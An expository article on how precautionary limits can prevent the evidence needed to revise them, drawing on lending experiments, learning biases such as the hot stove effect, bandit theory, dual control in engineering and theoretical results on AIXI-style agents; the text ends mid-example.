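# When Precautionary Limits Block the Evidence Needed to Revise Them

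## What self-locking caution is

Self-locking caution is a limit that stays in force because it prevents the observations that would show it to be too strict. The limit can be any rule, threshold or constraint that prevents some actions. A designer may set it, a legislature may enact it, or a learning system may arrive at it through its own estimates. The problem occurs in machine learning, in the control of physical equipment, in law and in the oversight of advanced AI systems.

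Consumer lending offers a clear example. Suppose a few borrowers who recently changed jobs default, and the lender decides to reject all such applicants. From then on, its new repayment records cover only people in steady jobs. The early defaults may have been bad luck, and most job-changers might repay, but the lender can't find out because it no longer lends to them.

### The lending problem and its vocabulary

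*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the situation. Applicants arrive one after another, and the lender sees a description of each before deciding. If the lender rejects an applicant, it earns nothing and does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. If it approves the applicant, it earns one unit if the borrower repays and loses one unit if the borrower defaults, and it learns which happened. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, a loan is worth 2*p* − 1 units on average, so the lender should approve anyone whose *p* is above one half. But the lender does not know *p* and can learn it only by making loans.

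The general name for this arrangement is one-sided feedback. The decision-maker sees the outcome only if it takes the action. This is common outside banking too. A court that decides on release observes re-offending only among the people it releases (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020, *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*). *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) adds the examples of hiring software, which receives information only about the candidates a firm hired, and predictive policing, which records crime only where officers patrol.

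A false rejection means refusing something that would have gone well, such as a loan to a job-changer who would have repaid, and a false acceptance means allowing something that goes badly. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from it, as when a lender approves a doubtful applicant to see what happens. Regret is how much less the lender earned in total than it would have under the best possible policy. Researchers usually want regret to be sublinear, which means that the average shortfall per applicant goes to zero as the number of applicants grows.

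A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the possible states of the world before it has data. A lender with a pessimistic enough prior about job-changers will refuse the first one who applies, even if it has never made a bad loan. A trap is a state or outcome from which the learner cannot recover, whatever it does later, such as a default large enough to bankrupt the lender.

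### Three conditions that together produce the lock

A limit locks when all of the following hold:

1. The limit determines which outcomes the decision-maker sees.
2. No other source supplies the missing outcomes.
3. Revision of the limit depends on those outcomes.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a lender who updates its estimates after every loan can still lock itself out of the evidence needed to correct them. In their construction, one applicant in ten belongs to a group that shares no relevant features with anyone else, so loans to other people provide no information about it. The group's true average return is slightly above the lender's cutoff, but the lender starts with only a small, noisy sample of the group's outcomes. With some fixed probability, the noise pushes the lender's estimate below the cutoff. The lender then refuses the whole group and may never collect another observation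 that could raise its estimate. The expected loss grows at least in proportion to the number of future applicants.

The proof covers only groups whose true value is close to the cutoff. The gap can be at most the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of early observations from the group. With a hundred early observations, that is a tenth of the standard deviation. The theorem therefore describes an error that is modest for each applicant but unlimited in duration. A larger initial sample narrows the range of errors the theorem covers, but a lender with a bad prior and no sample has no such protection.

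Caution stops being self-locking if any one of the three conditions fails. A lender can bring this about most directly by no longer letting its rule decide every case. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a firm that did so. It made small four-month loans in South Africa at an annual rate of about 200 percent and normally turned down half of its new applicants. For two months in late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted their rejections into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. Software then picked 325 of the marginal cases at random and prompted the officers to approve them. The officers complied in 53 percent of these cases, producing 172 loans that the ordinary criteria would have ruled out.

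Borrowers repaid 71.5 percent of those loans in full, compared with 76.4 percent for first-time borrowers whom the same branches had approved in the usual way. At least some of the rejections had been mistaken. Karlan and Zinman estimate a profit of about $32 per extra loan. They call their profit estimates speculative, but the firm's managers thought the loans comfortably worth making.

That result may not apply more widely. The officers chose which prompts to follow, so the 172 borrowers were probably the more promising of the marginal group. The firm had relaxed its limit only for that group, so the 705 hopeless cases had no chance of selection and the firm learned nothing about them.

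Caution also stops being self-locking if someone else supplies the data. If a rival lent to job-changers and reported their repayments to a credit bureau, the first lender could see the results without risking its own money. But there may be less outside data than expected, because one firm's refusals also leave other firms with less information. In the South African experiment, applicants whom the software had picked for approval were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the others to have a credit score about a year later. Having a score in turn raised an applicant's chance of approval.

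The remaining way out is to let the limit change on grounds other than the missing outcomes. A rule against lending to job-changers might lapse after two years unless someone renews it. If it lapsed, loans would resume and produce evidence, whether or not anyone had reason to doubt the rule. A manager's hunch can also lead to a change. The South African firm agreed to the experiment because its senior managers already believed that branch staff were too strict. They had not yet seen any repayments from the refused group, and requiring that evidence first would have prevented the experiment.

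Obtaining the evidence that a limit had blocked does not guarantee that the limit will change. A bank holding company absorbed the South African firm before the firm could apply the results to its lending policy, and Karlan and Zinman could not find out whether the criteria ever changed.

### Why excessive strictness stays hidden

An overly strict limit is harder to detect than an overly loose one, because a loose limit tends to cause visible harm, while the absence of harm under a strict limit looks like success. Pacchiano and colleagues call false acceptances "self-correcting" and false rejections "self-fulfilling", and some arithmetic with their payoffs shows how much the results of the two errors can differ.

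Suppose job-changers repay with probability 0.4 and the lender wrongly accepts them. Each loan loses 0.2 units on average, so after a hundred loans the lender has lost about 20 units. It has also seen about forty repayments, when it needed more than fifty to make a profit. That is decent evidence, so the lender stops lending to them and its regret levels off. Now suppose they repay with probability 0.6 and the lender wrongly refuses them. Each refusal forgoes 0.2 units on average, so after a hundred applicants the shortfall is again about 20 units. But refusals give the lender no repayment data, so it keeps refusing job-changers. Its regret grows linearly, reaching about 2,000 units after ten thousand applicants.

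Meanwhile, the lender's ordinary performance figures look healthy. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports data from Kreditech, a German lender that accepted 39,579 of 59,593 applications and rejected 18,047. The repayment status of every rejected applicant is unknown. In a sample that the lender's scoring had not filtered, the default rate was 1.7 times the rate among accepted applicants. The scoring was therefore useful, and many of the rejections were surely right, but thousands of others could still have been wrong. A lender can't tell from a low default rate among approved borrowers how many good applicants it rejected. If it tightened its criteria further, that rate would probably fall again.

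Pay can reinforce the bias. At the South African firm, branch managers' earnings depended partly on loan performance, so a default cost them money, while turning away a good borrower had no measurable cost to them. Management had told loan officers to always follow the software's prompts, but compliance was 53 percent, which Karlan and Zinman link to the officers' financial incentive to avoid risk.

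The asymmetry has important exceptions. If a borrower defaults on a four-month loan, the loss appears in the lender's accounts within months, under the borrower's name. Other harms take decades to appear or are hard to trace to a cause. Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved the link to lung disease. By the time researchers established it, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. When harm is slow or diffuse, people can fail to notice for a long time that a limit is too loose, just as they can with one that is too strict.

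### Two kinds of caution that resemble it

Some cautious policies are wasteful but still allow learning. A lender might refuse most job-changers but approve a few at random, testing less often as evidence accumulates. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to early work by Helmbold and others on "apple tasting", which randomly turned some rejections into acceptances, with a probability that fell over time. Such a lender loses some good business and deliberately risks some bad loans, but its mistakes eventually stop. The random tests are not always worthwhile. In a study of spam filtering, Sculley found that this scheme did worse than following the current estimates.

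Charging doubtful applicants a higher interest rate also keeps repayment data coming in. But the rate may itself affect whether the borrower repays, which *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* calls an "outcome feedback loop". The lender then learns about job-changers who pay the higher rate, which is not quite what it wanted to know.

Other caution is correct because a test could be fatal. Suppose a small lender receives an application for a loan equal to its entire capital. The applicant will probably repay, but a default would close the firm before it could earn back the loss, so refusing may well be right. This refusal can still meet all three conditions for a lock: the lender sees no outcome, nobody else supplies one, and the policy never changes.

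The lender's records look the same whether its caution is justified in this way or merely self-locking. The two cases differ in how bad the worst result of a test could be. For the South African firm, that result was trivial. The median loan in the experiment was $127, and the firm, one of the largest and most profitable in its market, could afford to be wrong 172 times. The small lender cannot afford a single such mistake, so it would need a smaller test, such as a loan for a tenth of the sum, that could still teach it something about the larger one.

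### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule in law and public policy for acting before the evidence is complete. It holds that uncertainty about a threatened harm is no reason to delay protecting against it. Of its many formulations, the usual example of a weak one is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The usual example of a strong one is the statement from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It applies to any activity that raises threats of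 harm to human health or the environment, calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Legal scholars disagree about the strong version. Sunstein (2003) rejects it as paralyzing in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, while Sachs (2011) defends it in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*.

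Neither version is self-locking by definition. A proponent who bears the burden of proof can meet it if the rules allow the trials that would produce the proof. Caution becomes self-locking when the same measure requires evidence of safety and prohibits every way of gathering it.

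## How avoidance freezes a mistaken belief

The lender that turns away job-changers can hold on to a mistaken belief about them without being prejudiced or miscalculating. It only has to repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly, as most learners do. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

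The lender's asymmetry between bad loans and mistaken refusals applies to any estimate a learner forms from its own trials. A learner that overestimates an option keeps trying it and corrects the error, but one that underestimates it stops trying, so most errors that survive are underestimates.

Denrell and March argue that this biases learners against risky options and new ones. Early results are more likely to mislead when outcomes vary a lot, and a new option has no long record to outweigh a bad start. Learners would behave this way even without a timid temperament or a culture that resists change, though an observer might blame either one.

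### A worked example

Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays +2 or −1 with equal chance. The risky option is better, since it earns 0.5 per trial on average. A learner starts with the risky option, keeps a running total of its payoffs, and switches to the safe option once the total drops below zero. The safe option provides no information about the risky one, so the learner never goes back.

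Let *q* be the chance that a learner whose total is 0 eventually quits. Half the time the next trial pays −1, and the learner quits at once. Otherwise the total rises to 2, and the learner quits only if the total later falls to −1, which is three units lower. The total never falls by more than one unit at a time, so it has to pass through 1 and 0 on the way. Each one-unit descent repeats the original problem and has chance *q*. The three descents are independent, so the chance of all three is *q*³. This gives

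*q* = 1/2 + *q*³/2.

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives *q*³ − 2*q* + 1 = 0, which factors into (*q* − 1)(*q*² + *q* − 1) = 0. The total rises by 0.5 per trial on average, so some learners never fall below zero. This rules out *q* = 1, which would mean that every learner quits. Therefore *q* is the other positive root, (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

So about 62 learners in 100 abandon the better option for good, 50 of them after a single trial. If the risky option instead pays +1 or −2 with equal chance, it loses 0.5 per trial on average, and every learner who tries it eventually quits, after losing about 1.6 units on average. The same rule therefore always corrects the mistake of accepting a bad option, but more often than not it makes learners reject a good one permanently.

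Suppose the learner must complete ten trials of the +2 or −1 option before it may quit. If *W* of the ten trials pay +2, the total is 3*W* − 10. With three wins or fewer, which has a probability of 176/1024, or about 0.172, the total is negative and the learner quits immediately. With four wins the total is 2, and the chance of quitting later is *q*³, about 0.236. With five wins the total is 5, and the chance is *q*⁶, about 0.056. Each further win multiplies the chance by *q*³. Weighting these later chances by the probability of each number of wins adds about 0.065, so the overall chance of quitting is about 0.24. Fifty compulsory trials would reduce it to a little over 1 percent.

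Compulsory trials increase losses when the option is bad. Ten trials of the option that pays +1 or −2 lose 5 units on average, compared with 1.6 for a learner who is free to quit. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off more generally. Slower adaptation, less precise adaptation and less reliable memory of past results all weaken the bias against risky and new options, but they also make the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

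### Sampling less is enough

The learner in the example stops completely, but a bad impression often only makes people try something less. For example, an employer that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it runs short of applicants. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that merely trying something less also produces a bias.

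In Denrell's illustration, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative, and then averages all the payoffs. The expected value of this final average is −0.141, although the true mean is 0, and 58.7 percent of learners end up with a negative average. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of 5 the expected average is −0.705.

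This happens because early results keep more weight when fewer payoffs follow them. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more with an expected value of 0 bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. Lucky and unlucky starts are equally common, but more payoffs follow the lucky ones and dilute them more. Denrell proves that the average is too low in expectation for any payoff distribution, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample.

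Simple averaging ignores how few observations lie behind a bad impression. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior and gives small samples less weight, but Denrell finds that this removes the bias only on average. The average final belief across all Bayesian learners equals the mean of the prior, because a rational learner cannot expect its own belief to move in a predictable direction. But if payoffs and prior are both normal, and learners sample more after a good start, more than half of them end up too pessimistic, with a belief below the prior mean. These pessimists hold mild opinions based on little data, and a smaller number of optimists offset them in the average with stronger opinions based on more data.

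Denrell's learners have only two periods, so the theorem describes a bias at one point in time, not a permanent one. A learner that kept drawing even one observation per period would eventually correct its average. The error lasts only if sampling stops altogether or declines so fast that the later observations never outweigh the early ones.

### A beekeeping experiment

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, tested whether avoidance misleads people in this way. They asked 101 online participants to play beekeepers. The cartoon bees came in sixteen varieties, which differed in their legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. A quarter of the varieties were dangerous, and these shared a particular combination of two features. On each of 64 trials, a participant saw a bee from a new hive and chose whether to harvest the honey. Harvesting from a friendly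 hive added 2 cents to the participant's bonus, harvesting from a dangerous one took away 10 cents, and avoiding a hive cost nothing.

One group received feedback only on the hives they harvested. The other group also found out whether a hive had been friendly each time they avoided one. Both groups then took a surprise test with no feedback. The group with full feedback chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for the group with one-sided feedback.

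Participants with one-sided feedback tended to follow a rule that was too broad. If the dangerous bees were striped and had antennae, for example, a participant might avoid every striped bee, and so never harvest the hives that would reveal that striped bees without antennae were friendly. The best-fitting rule of this kind matched 83 percent of choices in the group with one-sided feedback and 74 percent in the other group. A participant who follows such a rule avoids every dangerous hive but also a third of the friendly ones, and so earns 16 cents per sixteen hives instead of the 24 cents the correct rule would earn.

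This trap can occur without bad luck. A given variety of bee always produced the same result, so no participant had an unrepresentative experience with any hive. Participants who erred had extended a correct lesson to cases they then never checked. In the researchers' simulations of a similar task, a learner that received the same amount of feedback, but on randomly chosen trials, developed no lasting bias. The bias therefore depended on which observations were missing, not how many.

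The experiment leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested nearly everything and got stung often. Participants with one-sided feedback guessed that 35.8 percent of hives were dangerous, while those with full feedback guessed 28.2 percent. The true figure was 25 percent. The difference between the groups' guesses fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Rich and Gureckis also say that the original hot stove effect, in which one unlucky experience makes people avoid a single option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

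Participants with one-sided feedback harvested more than the others during the first sixteen trials, which suggests that they saw some value in finding out, but they stopped too early. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports further experiments in which people fell into the trap despite added measures that should have helped them avoid it. Children may be less susceptible. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes a similar task in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better.

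### Why even an optimal learner can stop

The learners so far have reacted to past results without planning what to find out. Even a learner that counts the value of information may stop testing before it knows the answer, as Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. Rothschild considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The problem resembles a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, which statisticians call a two-armed bandit. The seller plans over an infinite future but discounts later profits, so a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar now. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild found that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually and may charge the worse price forever.

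In a simplified case, a learner chooses between a safe option that yields 0 and an uncertain option that is either good or bad. If the uncertain option is good, it wins 1 unit with probability 0.6 and loses 1 unit with probability 0.4, for an average of +0.2 per trial. If it is bad, those probabilities are reversed and the average is −0.2. The learner initially considers the two cases equally likely, and it values a unit received next round at *δ* units now, where *δ* is less than 1.

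Let *p* be the learner's current probability that the option is good, and suppose that one more trial would settle the question. The trial earns 0.2*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) on average. If the option is good, the learner can use it in every later round, which adds an expected 0.2*p* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). The total is negative whenever the odds that the option is good, *p*/(1 − *p*), are below 1 − *δ*. A real trial provides less information, so an optimal learner must stop trying the option by the time the odds fall that low.

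If *δ* is 0.9, the learner must stop once the odds are below 1 to 10. Each loss multiplies the odds by 2/3 and each win by 3/2, so the learner must stop by the time losses outnumber wins by six. The probability that a good option ever reaches that point is (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 9 percent. If *δ* is 0.99, the learner can continue until losses outnumber wins by twelve, and the probability is about 0.8 percent. The true chances of wrongly giving up are at least this large, because the learner may stop sooner.

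Greater patience makes the mistake rarer, but any discounting leaves some chance of it. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012) cites a stronger result by Banks and Sundaram that, with discounting, whenever the optimal strategy selects an option, it has a positive probability of selecting that option forever. But according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule for an undiscounted problem leads to complete learning.

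Rothschild's seller stops testing when, given everything it knows, the expected cost of another test exceeds the expected benefit. This is not an error of judgment, so a lock does not prove that the policy behind it was unreasonable.

Refusals can also make later decisions harder. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a firm that decides each period whether to promote a junior employee or bring in an untested outsider. The firm observes only the joint output of its junior and senior staff, so promoting someone whose work it already knows lets it judge the next junior more accurately. If it rejects the junior, its information falls back to a baseline level. When the standard for promotion is demanding, past promotions make further promotions more likely, so two firms with the same policy can appear to have different standards because one started with a few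 rejections. When the standard is lenient enough, more accurate judgments can instead make the next promotion less likely.

### Actions that produce no information

A learner can also get stuck without giving anything up. Harrison and colleagues study a seller who quotes a price *p* to each customer in turn. In one of their examples, a customer buys with probability either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and the seller does not know which formula is right. At a price of 1, both formulas give a probability of one half, so the seller's belief does not change however many sales and refusals it sees.

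The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of two thirds, the expected chance of a sale is 1 − 0.5*p*, and the price that maximizes expected revenue from the next customer is exactly 1. A seller who looks only one customer ahead will charge 1 forever, losing about 8 percent of the attainable revenue if the first formula is true and 6 percent if the second is.

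Few sellers would start with exactly that belief, but Harrison and colleagues show that a short-sighted seller's beliefs can converge to it from other starting points. They also show that a seller who keeps its prices away from the uninformative price learns the truth exponentially fast, and that two modified versions of the short-sighted policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive.

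In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2012) explain how a learner's belief can be drawn toward a critical value at which its chosen action is uninformative. As the belief approaches that value, the chosen action approaches the uninformative one, so each outcome carries less information. The next outcome is then unlikely to move the belief much farther away, but may well move it much closer. They call this a ratchet effect and prove that it can trap even a learner who values experimentation. Their proof applies to learners who give the future a small positive weight, so it does not show that very patient learners face the same danger.

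Customers may also have reasons to keep a seller from learning what they would pay. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) first considers a seller who meets two different buyers with the same unknown chance of valuing the product highly. Every buyer accepts the low price, so only the response to the high price is informative. If all values of the unknown chance are equally likely at the start, and the high price is 1, the seller gives up expected profit on the first sale to experiment only when the low price is between 0.50 and about 0.56. Above that range, it charges the low price twice and learns nothing. Experimenting works even less well when the same buyer returns for the second purchase, because a buyer who would gladly pay the high price may refuse it to get a lower one next time. The seller then often does best to post a price that reveals nothing.

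### The turn-off phenomenon in control engineering

A controller is a device or program that adjusts an input to keep some quantity near a target, as a thermostat adjusts a heater. Its inputs can have any size, so it can become more cautious by degrees without ever deciding to stop. Let *x* be the current distance from the target and *u* the input. A simple model of the next distance is

*x*′ = *ax* + *bu* + noise.

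Here *a* is the share of the current distance that carries over to the next step, and *b* is the strength of the input's effect. The controller knows *a* but is uncertain about *b*. Its belief about *b* has mean *m* and variance *v*, and the noise has mean 0 and variance *N*.

Suppose the controller wants to make the expected value of *x*′² as small as possible. That expected value is

(*ax* + *mu*)² + *vu*² + *N*.

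The first term is the squared distance if *b* equals its expected value. The second is the extra spread that comes from uncertainty about *b*, and it grows with the size of the input. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives 2*m*(*ax* + *mu*) + 2*vu* = 0, and therefore

*u* = −*amx*/(*m*² + *v*).

Control engineers call this cautious control. If *v* is zero, the formula becomes −*ax*/*m*, which cancels the expected deviation completely. As *v* grows, the input shrinks toward zero.

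The size of the input also determines how much the controller learns. After it observes *x*′, it can subtract *ax*, which leaves *bu* plus noise. Dividing by *u* gives a measurement of *b* whose error has variance *N*/*u*². For normal distributions, the reciprocals of the variances add up, so the new variance *v*′ satisfies

1/*v*′ = 1/*v* + *u*²/*N*.

The information gained is therefore proportional to *u*². Halving the input cuts it to a quarter. With *a*, *m*, *x* and *N* all equal to 1, the two formulas give these results:

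| Variance of *b* before acting | Cautious input *u* | Information gained, *u*²/*N* | Variance of *b* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 8.26 |
| 99 | −0.01 | 0.0001 | 98.03 |

The controller that most needs to learn about *b* removes the smallest share of its uncertainty at each step. A single step removes 20 percent of the uncertainty at a variance of 1, but only about 1 percent at a variance of 99. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) describes the limiting case, in which the uncertainty is so large that the controller practically stops acting and learning. This is called the "turn-off phenomenon" in control theory.

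With a finite variance and a constant *b*, the controller would not be stuck forever. If *x* and *m* stayed at 1, it would need more than a hundred cautious steps to bring the variance from 99 down to 1, whereas a single input of −1 would do so in one step. But *b* may drift, perhaps because the equipment wears. A cautious step in this example never removes more than one unit of variance, so if the drift adds more than one unit per step, the uncertainty grows without limit, the inputs shrink toward zero, and the controller turns off for good.

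### Dual control and deliberate probing

A controller would stay active if it ignored the uncertainty, treated its best estimate of *b* as the truth and used the full input −*ax*/*m*. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Klenske and Hennig note that it often overshoots badly at the start or after a change in the system. In the example with a variance of 99, the full input of −1 gives an expected squared distance of 100 at the next step, compared with about 2 under cautious control. Cautious control is the best policy if only the next step matters.

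A controller that looks further ahead may do better by accepting some of that cost, because better knowledge of *b* will improve its later inputs. Feldbaum introduced this idea in 1960–61 as dual control, in which each input both moves the system toward the target and generates information. Klenske and Hennig show that generating information matters only if the plan covers at least two steps. The last input in any plan cannot help a later one, so it should be cautious, but an earlier input may be worth enlarging as a probe.

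A probe can be smaller than the full input. With a variance of 99, an input of −0.3 gives an expected squared distance of about 10.4 and reduces the variance to about 10. Whether this probe is worthwhile depends on how many steps remain and how much the knowledge would improve each one. For a two-step problem of this kind, Klenske and Hennig used simulation to compute the expected total cost of each possible first input. The cost was lowest at inputs on either side of zero, not at zero.

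The best probe can rarely be found exactly, because the controller has to plan for the state of the system and its own future beliefs together, and those beliefs depend on its inputs in a complicated way. Even for the one-line model above with a two-step plan, no formula gives the expected cost. Engineers therefore use approximations. Some add a small test signal to the cautious input, some set a minimum input size or a maximum tolerable variance, and others include a reward for learning in the cost function. Klenske and Hennig extended an approximate method from the 1970s to more flexible models, and the extended method produced structured exploration in simulations.

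### When probing makes the worst case worse

A result from August 2026 shows that probing is not always the right response to uncertainty. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies the system

*x*′ = *ax* + *u* + *w*.

This time the effect of the input is known, but *a* is uncertain and can lie anywhere between −Δ and Δ. An adversary chooses *a* and, at every step, a disturbance *w* between −1 and 1. The system starts at *x* = 0, and the controller tries to minimize the largest distance from zero that *x* ever reaches. Ho proves that the smallest bound on this distance that any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

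The controller that achieves it never experiments. It tracks the range of values of *a* that fit the data and applies the input that would cancel *ax* if *a* were the midpoint of that range. At the start the midpoint is 0, so the controller applies no input.

Suppose Δ is 3. The adversary's worst attack begins with a disturbance that pushes *x* from 0 to 1. This reveals nothing about *a*, because *a* was multiplied by zero. The controller doesn't know the sign of *a*, and any input could push *x* further from 0 for one of the two signs, so it applies none. If *a* is 3 and the next disturbance is 1, *x* jumps to 4. Only *a* = 3 could have produced a jump that large, so the controller now knows *a* exactly and can keep *x* between −1 and 1 from then on.

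Now suppose the controller starts with a probe of 0.5. The adversary pushes in the same direction, and *x* goes to 1.5. The controller still learns nothing about *a*, because *x* was zero when it acted. At the next step *x* can reach 3 × 1.5 + 1 = 5.5. The probe has raised the worst case by 1.5, because the system multiplied the initial 0.5 by 3 before the controller received any information from the probe. In general, a probe of size *η* at the start adds *η*Δ to the worst case.

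A separate testing phase does no better. Ho shows that if the controller experiments for a while and then fixes its estimate permanently, its worst case for Δ of at least 1 is at least 1 + 2Δ, which is 7 in this example. If its test inputs never exceed the size of the disturbances, its worst case has no upper limit, because the adversary can cancel each test input exactly. Then *x* stays at zero and the controller commits to an estimate without any data.

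Dual control calls for probing and Ho's controller avoids it, partly because they count penalties differently. Dual control minimizes the expected total penalty over many steps, so a probe that raises the penalty now can be worthwhile if it lowers later ones. Ho's criterion counts only the largest penalty at any moment, so if a probe raises that peak, good steps afterwards cannot compensate. This criterion suits a system that must never cross a limit, such as the maximum pressure in a tank. A controller that plans for an adversary, as Ho's does, can still have reason to probe. In work by Rantzer that Ho cites, the controller also faces an adversary, but the penalty accumulates over time and the best policy can include exploration.

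The two problems also differ in what the controller can learn while it waits. In the turn-off example, the unknown *b* multiplies the input, so a controller that applies no input learns nothing about *b*. In Ho's system, the unknown *a* multiplies the state, so whenever a disturbance pushes *x* away from zero, the next observation gives information about *a*. An adversary could prevent this by leaving *x* near zero, but then no large deviation would occur. Ho's passive controller therefore avoids the lock because it can learn what it needs without acting.

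## When any untried action might be fatal

A learner that gets information only by acting faces a harder problem than Ho's controller if some untried action could be a trap. Avoiding every untried action may leave it with an unfounded belief forever, but trying to learn everything will eventually lead it to take the action that destroys it. Mathematicians have proved a version of each outcome.

### The dogmatic prior

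AIXI is an idealized agent that assigns some probability to every environment a computer program could generate, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It therefore never rules out the true environment. For an observer that only makes predictions, this is roughly enough for experience to correct any bad beliefs it starts with. Such an observer makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence a program could produce, and a different prior changes the limit only by a constant.

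An agent that chooses actions has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they like. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a policy that a computer could carry out, such as never leaving a certain room, and a small number *ε*, such as 0.01.
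2. Take an ordinary prior that gives every computable environment some probability.
3. Define a "hell" environment. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, it produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior implies. After any departure from the policy, it gives zero reward forever.
4. Combine hell and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to *ε*.

With *ε* at 0.01, the agent starts about 99 percent sure that leaving the room leads to hell. The remaining 1 percent covers every computable environment, so the combination still counts as a universal prior.

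While the agent stays in the room, hell and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give different probabilities to the evidence, so the odds stay at 1 to *ε* however long the agent waits.

If the agent leaves, it believes its reward will be zero with probability 1/(1 + *ε*) and at most 1 otherwise, so the value of leaving is at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*), or about 0.0099. If it stays, hell and the ordinary prior predict the same rewards, so the value of staying is the same as under the ordinary prior. If that value is above *ε*, staying is the only optimal action.

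The agent can abandon the chosen policy only once it expects very little reward from it, because then it has little to lose. With *ε* at 0.01, it would stay in the room for an expected 2 percent of the maximum reward, even if it could have earned the full amount next door. With a smaller *ε*, it would stay for even less.

Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but milder ones can have a similar effect. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, calls the general problem "Bayesian paranoia". In Kosoy's example, an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, so it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. Even a small probability of hell can deter the agent if the possible gain is small. Suppose it earns a reward of 0.50 with its arm down and would earn 0.51 with it up, unless lifting it leads to hell. The agent will keep its arm down if it gives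 hell a probability of just 2 percent.

### The danger of trying everything

Leike and Hutter note that an added exploration rule can reduce the problem. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent exploring enough to guarantee success everywhere faces the opposite danger. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. This standard is so lenient that even an agent in a trap meets it, because nothing better is possible from there.

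Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that it stops getting recognizable opportunities to act in ways that have even a small fixed probability of destroying it. An autopilot that had no way to crash its plane would have lost most of its control over the plane, though a chess program would lose nothing by being incapacitated in this sense. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns near-maximal reward forever.

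Suppose the agent enters a certain cave seven times and then never again, although it keeps passing the entrance. Imagine another environment that matches the true one until the eighth visit and then gives maximal reward forever. A program could generate this environment, and nothing the agent has seen rules it out. There, an agent that stayed out of the cave would keep missing the maximal reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore enter an eighth time. The same argument then requires a ninth visit, and so on without end.

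If each visit carries at least a 1 percent chance of destruction, the agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 visits and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunities stop coming.

The theorem sets no date for this, and it covers only agents that must succeed in every computable environment. If designers could rule out imaginary heavens in advance, their agent could explore less. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, which means there are no traps.

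A Bayesian agent such as AIXI lacks the guarantee and, like Rothschild's seller, may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 50 percent chance of giving 0 forever, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on.

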